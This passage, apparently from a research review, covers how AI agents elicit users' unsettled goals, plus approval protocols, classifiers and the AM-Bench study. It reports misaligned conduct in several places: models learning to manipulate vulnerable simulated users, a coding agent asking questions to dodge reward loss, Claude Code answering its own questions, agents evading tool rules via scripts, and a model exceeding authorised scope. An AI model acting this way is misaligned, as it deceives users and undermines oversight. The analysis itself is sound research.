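Kim and colleagues built a simulator of users who have not settled their goals. A language model lists the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing satisfies, then arranges them in a tree from general to specific. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". The simulated user starts with only the general requirements and can't mention the others. The user can mention a more specific requirement once the assistant shows something that satisfies it or asks about it directly. Near misses also count, so the user can gradually discover a requirement by seeing enough related options.

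If $I_t$ is the set of wishes that the user has discovered by turn $t$, the assistant's reply earns

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \text{length penalty},$$

where the penalty is at most 1. The table gives discovery scores for versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They measure the share of wishes that the user discovered, leaving out those that every model or no model uncovered.

| Version | Stories (%) | Articles (%) | Drawings (%) |
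|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Prompted to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| COLLABLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Trained on discovery (imitation, then DPO) | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

COLLABLLM, which Wu and colleagues trained to collaborate with users who have complete goals, did worse than the original model on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to ask clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The prompted version of Llama had the same problem. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options when given the same prompt, and its score on stories rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results partly follow from the simulator's rules, which prevent users from answering questions about wishes they haven't discovered.

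The benefit for real people is less clear. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the assistant trained on discovery, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, 21 people gave the trained assistant such a rating and 20 gave it to the original. However, people seemed to become satisfied sooner with the trained assistant.

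This method still deletes parts of a complete specification, because the tree comes from a finished work. The simulated user can't state the missing parts at first, but they exist from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model users discovering what they want rather than constructing it, so the assistant can only bring out wishes the user is already disposed to have.

Two other simulators also set the user's final goal in advance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes one that takes a task with a checkable answer, makes it the last turn of a conversation, and invents the earlier intents that led to it. The simulator in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reveals the goal in stages. Without this staging in a shopping task, GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after about 8 turns instead of 10, and its reward rose from 0.98 to 1.22. Training with users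 who know exactly what they want may therefore make the agent's job look easier than it is.

### When a question steers the answer

If people form a preference while answering a question, the question can influence that preference. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

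A reward for satisfaction could teach an agent to ask questions that steer undecided users towards what it does best. Suppose an assistant's emotional essays satisfy 90% of the people who want them, but its restrained essays satisfy only 60%. After a neutral question, half of the undecided users settle on each style, and 75% end up satisfied. If the assistant instead asks "Shall I make it heartfelt?" and 80% settle on the emotional style, satisfaction rises to 84%. Training would favour the leading question, even though the assistant is no better at writing either kind of essay.

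*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more troubling example. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that learns to maximise her later satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

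Scoring the assistant by Alice's original preferences would remove that incentive, but it could also lock in preferences that she would later have good reason to change. In the essay example, every draft would be judged by the request for "a unique tone", which hardly distinguishes one draft from another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or penalizes risk so heavily that the best action is often to do nothing.

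In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens in real products, but it shows that a model can behave well on average and still manipulate some users.

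Some influence is necessary, because the essay writer needed the drafts to work out what they wanted. Doctors are in a similar position, because explaining the options helps to construct a patient's preferences. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that offers several distinct openings leaves more of the decision to the user than one that suggests its favourite. Developers could measure steering by randomly varying a question's wording and the order of its options, then checking whether users' final goals change as a result.

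### Learning from what users do next

A reward can be based on how people react to a draft, even if no one wrote down a goal in advance. People edit drafts, complain about them, keep them or throw them away, and these reactions reflect whatever goal they have formed by then.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for these reactions in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on a reply, and after the fifth turn the share was 83%. One of the paper's methods has a model rewrite a reply using the user's next message, then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

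When a judge model compared replies with ChatGPT's, Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of the time before this training and 52.0% afterwards. Ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time. But a version that rewrote replies without seeing the users' feedback won 46.3% of the time against ChatGPT, so about 70% of the gain in win rate against ChatGPT didn't depend on the feedback.

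The data were also noisy. Without reward models to filter out poor examples, Jin and colleagues' method improved the score by only 2.5 points, so it still relied on those models to select which human reactions to use. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's replies, but the researchers replaced these with replies from Llama.

For goal elicitation, the larger problem is that the method mainly teaches a model to anticipate complaints, because the preferred reply already takes the user's complaint into account. This helps when the user had a preference all along, but it could mislead the model when the user formed the preference only by seeing the first reply.

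Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on live use of its product. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion is worth making when

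$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) > 0,$$

which means when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A model can therefore learn from real people when an interruption is worthwhile, at least when they respond within seconds.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that the company collects users' reactions, updates the model's weights, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much of the improvement came from better questions.

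Cursor reports that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. The agent then does better to ask whenever it expects an edit to fail more than half the time, even if the answer wouldn't help. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Training with real users didn't prevent the problem, because designers still had to turn the users' behaviour into a score.

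Simple signs of approval have a similar weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. "Love" reactions also correlated with users returning over the long term. But according to the paper, the score mainly captures positive tone, so a cheerful assistant could score well without finding out what users want.

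The timing of the reaction matters too. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to where they started within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. Someone who approves an essay as soon as it is finished may therefore be expressing a preference that won't last. Checking whether they still use the essay a week later gives better evidence, although it wouldn't rule out a lasting change such as Alice's. Later reactions are also rarer and harder to trace to a particular question. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer because users will be judging a complete result.

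### Whether external protocols avoid the problem

A fixed questionnaire depends on the user having a settled goal at least as much as training does. If a form requires a tone before the agent starts writing, the user may pick one just to get past the question, and the agent will treat it as a firm instruction. NJFun could rely on fixed questions because its callers worked from written instructions on what to look for.

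A value-of-information calculation can make the same mistake. REVOIR assumes that the user has a particular intent and can describe it. Suppose knowing the tone would raise the value of an essay from 5 to 8. Asking about tone then seems to be worth 3, but it is worth 0.6 if only one user in five can answer. A developer could fix this by including "I don't know" among the possible replies. The value of a draft is harder to calculate, because a draft can help users form the preferences by which they will judge the final essay.

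Protocols in which the agent asks for a reaction depend less on the user having a settled goal. A rule could require the agent to show three rough openings before it writes the whole essay, so the user would only need to recognise what they like. The choice of openings could still steer the user. The same rule would waste time on a quarterly report that takes hours to prepare and depends on one fact the user already knows.

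## What can rules outside the model do that training cannot?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all build external protocols into their agents, although a model usually still writes the questions.

### The rules in current products

Before its research feature starts work, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the user can edit, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The product determines when questions can be asked, but a model decides whether to ask any. The help page doesn't specify what happens if the user ignores the questions.

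Developers who use the research model directly have to build this stage themselves, because that model never asks clarifying questions. OpenAI gives them sample instructions for a smaller model that questions the user and for another that turns the answers into a brief. The model writing the brief should list any missing detail as open-ended instead of inventing it. For the quarterly report, the brief would note that the user hadn't specified calendar or fiscal quarters, and the research model could use either.

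Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an option called "collaborative planning". If a developer switches it on, the agent returns a plan instead of starting work, and the user can change or approve the plan over several messages. A plan can reveal an assumption that the model would never have asked about. For example, a finance manager who reads "compile results for July to September" can see that the agent has assumed calendar quarters.

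Claude has a tool for asking users questions, called AskUserQuestion. Claude decides when to use it and writes the questions and possible answers. Anthropic limits each use to four questions, with two to four options each. Claude can use the tool repeatedly, so this limits the length of each interruption but not the number. Developers can't add their own questions to the tool, though they can build separate forms. If Claude starts other agents to handle parts of a task, those agents can't use the tool.

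Anthropic instructs developers to pause work until the user answers, however long that takes. Claude Code hasn't always waited. TimOnWeb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user's blog post, complains that it answered its own questions after 60 seconds of silence. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that the software adopts whichever option is selected when the time runs out. Anthropic has since turned the timeout off by default. Waiting may leave an overnight job idle until morning, while a timeout may lead the agent to build on an answer that the user never gave.

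An approval step can make the software ask the user even when the model doesn't notice that it should. When Claude tries to delete a file, for example, the software checks the action against a set of rules and asks the user if the rules don't settle whether to allow it. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, change it, or refuse and explain why. Anthropic explains that in a mode called "dontAsk", the software refuses the action instead of asking.

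| Protocol | Who decides to ask | Who writes the question | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question stage (ChatGPT) | The product sets the moment, a model decides whether | A model | Not specified |
| Plan to approve (Gemini) | The developer, through a setting | A model writes the plan | The agent has only a plan |
| Tool for asking (Claude) | The model | The model, up to four questions at a time | Work pauses, unless a timeout is on |
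| Approval step (Claude) | Rules and settings | The software shows the proposed action | Work pauses, or the software refuses |

### When the model is wrong about itself

An approval rule applies no matter how sure the model is. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot that is wrongly 99% sure acts without asking, which gives a value of 2. A rule that makes it wait for the human raises the value to 5.5. If the robot's 99% is accurate, the same rule lowers the value from 9.8 to 9.4. The rule is worth having if the robot's confidence is misplaced in more than about one case in ten. If each interruption also reduces the value by 1, that threshold rises to more than one in three.

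Developers can also check a rule more easily than a trained habit. They can read a rule such as "ask before sending email outside the company" and confirm that the software enforces it. A trained agent that asks before 99.9% of such emails sends one in every 1,000 without consent. To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below that, a developer would need about 3,000 test emails without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

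Users can change a rule immediately. Someone who is tired of approving edits can switch Claude Code to a mode that approves file changes automatically but still applies its other rules. Users of REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can likewise change its penalty for questions without retraining.

Rules can have gaps, though. They usually apply to particular tools, and an agent can often get the same result with a different one. A rule against using the email program wouldn't stop an agent that can run any Python script from sending the email with a script. Even a setting called "always_ask" has exceptions, because in some modes Claude Code can approve the action before the developer's approval step runs. A developer therefore has to check how the rules work together as well as each rule on its own.

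### Missing information and missing permission

Suppose the finance agent has finished the right report, knows the bank's address, and correctly believes that the user wants the bank to have the report. It has nothing left to ask about the goal, but it may still need consent to send the report, because the user, or someone above them, is entitled to decide when accounts are sent outside the company.

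A value-of-information calculation can miss the need for consent. If the agent treats consent as one more unknown and is 99% sure that the user would agree, asking appears to have almost no value. The user also may not be the right person to ask. For example, Claude Code can notify a developer's application that the organisation requires approval for a particular tool, whatever the user would like.

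Training can weaken a model's tendency to ask for permission. In Bao and colleagues' simulated shop, training with customers who communicated clearly made the model far more likely to make changes when the customer's "yes" hadn't reached it. A reward that penalised unauthorised changes might have prevented this, but an approval step in the shop's software would have blocked every such change without retraining.

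In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

A developer can sometimes remove an agent's ability to take an action, so the user has nothing to approve. ChatGPT's research feature can read from connected apps such as Google Drive, but OpenAI doesn't let it write to them during research.

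Approving an action doesn't give the agent information it lacks. A manager who approves "send report.pdf to the bank" has consented to the email but hasn't told the agent which quarters the report should cover. If the agent guessed wrong, the manager can catch the mistake only by opening the file.

### What people do with the prompts

Many approval prompts interrupt the user when nothing is unclear. Claude Code's original default, now called "Manual" mode, requires approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this stops people from starting a large task and walking away.

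According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have switched off some of these prompts, either by using a mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. This fits the earlier usage data, in which experienced users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions more often than new users did.

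Approving prompts without reading them would remove much of the benefit, though these figures don't measure how many people do so. In the off-switch example, suppose the human approves 80% of requests without looking and judges the rest as before. When the robot is overconfident, the value of the rule falls from 5.5 to 2.7, compared with 2 for having no rule. If each prompt also reduces the value to the human by more than 0.7, the robot would do better without the rule.

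Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a model that checks each action for signs of danger, such as deleting many files at once, before the action runs. It is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic reports that internal and outside research suggests this is safer than leaving the prompts to a typical user, but the company sells the product, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Some fixed rules still apply before the classifier. To keep commands from skipping it, Anthropic sets aside any user rule that would let the agent run any code.

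The classifier checks for dangerous actions, so it wouldn't catch a report on the wrong quarters. A rule for missing information would have to be something like "ask if the request is ambiguous", and a simple program can't tell whether "the quarterly report" is ambiguous at a particular company. The rule needs a model that can, and is only as good as that model's judgement. In the CIGAsk tests, an agent that relied on a prompt asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Sun's proposal also depends on a model's judgement, because its threshold is easy to inspect but a model has to produce the estimate it is applied to.

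### AM-Bench

If the software around a model affects how often it asks, the same model should ask at different rates in different harnesses. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw).

The researchers adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and repairing software, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request was to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary", and another version named the file without saying what to do with it. Every combination of model and harness attempted each version three times, with a five-minute limit per run, for a total of 20,160 runs.

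Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete request. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything that was missing. The table averages over all the models and harnesses, and a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking any of the original constraints.

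| Request | Asked (%) | Completed (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | – | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

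Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but still in fewer than a third of runs. In one good example, GLM-5.3 listed its tools, read the policy for a shared folder, and asked what permissions to set before it changed anything. But agents sometimes left tasks unfinished without asking. In one set of runs with missing goals, GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 tasks unfinished without breaking any rules, and asked a question in only 55 of them.

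When the constraints were left out of the requests, agents completed as many tasks as usual but broke the original constraints every time. An agent could break a constraint by following its instructions. In a scheduling task, the complete request banned certain private material, while the version without constraints told agents to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", which included the banned material. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models would respect a rule they could see. But a company shouldn't rely on agents' questions to protect its private files, because an agent is unlikely to ask about a restriction if nothing suggests that one exists.

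Blocking the banned tools in the harness would have prevented these violations, however the request was worded. AM-Bench didn't test this kind of block. The researchers switched off Codex's approval steps and ran it in non-interactive mode, which may also have discouraged questions.

On average across the six kinds of incomplete request, asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models. The first two columns of figures below give the standard deviation of the averages in percentage points. The other columns break down the variance in asking rates, calculated from the rates Huang and colleagues report for each combination.

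| | Spread, harnesses | Spread, models | Due to harness (%) | Due to model (%) | Due to the combination (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four harnesses | 7.4 | 3.9 | 46 | 12 | 41 |
| Without NullClaw | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

AM-Bench shows that a harness can make a large difference to how often agents ask, but almost all of the difference between harnesses comes from NullClaw. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in the others. With NullClaw excluded, the model matters much more than the harness, so the benchmark doesn't support a general claim that harnesses determine how often agents ask. When the request was complete, agents in NullClaw also asked roughly six percentage points more often than agents in the other harnesses, so some of their extra questions were unnecessary.

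Which harness gets more questions depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (11%) than in OpenClaw (19%).

The four harnesses differ in many ways at once, and Huang and colleagues didn't isolate what made agents ask more in NullClaw. A developer therefore can't use their results to decide whether to add a question stage or a cap. To find out, researchers would have to add one such rule to an otherwise unchanged harness.

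### Fixed rules with learned questions

Researchers have tested some designs that combine rules with training. CLARITI's developers put a fixed question stage before the coding agent started and trained a separate model to write the questions. This helped the agent solve more problems. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues capped the number of questions. The cap worked well in customer service, but they didn't train the models to ask within it.

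Claude's products combine approval rules with questions the model chooses to ask, and Anthropic trains Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous. Usage data from these products can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the training. A proper test would compare four versions of an agent: one with approval steps, one trained to ask, one with both and one with neither. It would count misunderstood requests and unauthorised actions separately, since approval steps should mainly reduce the latter.

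Training an agent with the approval steps in place could teach it to ask too little. In the earlier quarterly report example, producing a draft is better than asking a question when the user can easily reject a wrong draft, but not when the user misses half of the wrong ones. An agent trained with simulated users who check every draft would learn to skip a question it should ask real users. To prevent this, the simulated users would need to miss wrong drafts as often as real users do.

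### Calculations that produce training data

An explicit calculation can also be used to train a model. CLAIM and DialogGRPO both simulate replies to candidate questions, score the questions, and train a model on the results. AssistanceZero did something similar with its search, and could run without the search after training.

These experiments show that training can provide at least some of the benefit of planning ahead. None of the three used REVOIR's full calculation, which weighs each question against its burden on the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran that calculation for every request and didn't use its decisions to train a policy. Training a policy on those decisions could save much of the computation that REVOIR needs for each request. However, the policy would lose REVOIR's visible probabilities, and it would lose the adjustable penalty unless developers included the penalty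 in its input.

### Telling the policy what a question costs

Suppose that each training request comes with a number $c$, the current cost of one question, and that the agent can see it. If $S$ is the value of the result and $n$ the number of questions, the reward is

$$R = S - c\,n.$$

In the simplest version of the quarterly report example, acting at once is worth 7 and asking first is worth $10 - c$, so the agent should ask only when $c$ is below 3. A policy trained only with $c = 1$ learns to ask, and nothing in its training teaches it to stop when the user is in a meeting. If $c$ is 1 for some training requests and 4 for others, the policy has to learn to ask in the first case and act at once in the second, even when the request is the same. With GRPO, all the rollouts in a group would need the same $c$, because otherwise some would score higher just for having a lower $c$.

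Pu and colleagues tested a version of this without training. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked far fewer questions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it dropped the least valuable ones. Wu and colleagues did train with a penalty, but they fixed its rate for each kind of task.

Users of such a policy could change $c$ as easily as they change REVOIR's penalty, but they couldn't be sure it would respond correctly, especially to values outside its training range. Developers could run the same requests at many values of $c$ and check that the agent asks less as $c$ rises, and that it stops asking about chart colours before it stops asking about fiscal quarters. They would still want a fixed approval step for anything that needs consent, because the agent would learn to send the accounts to the bank without asking when $c$ is high enough.
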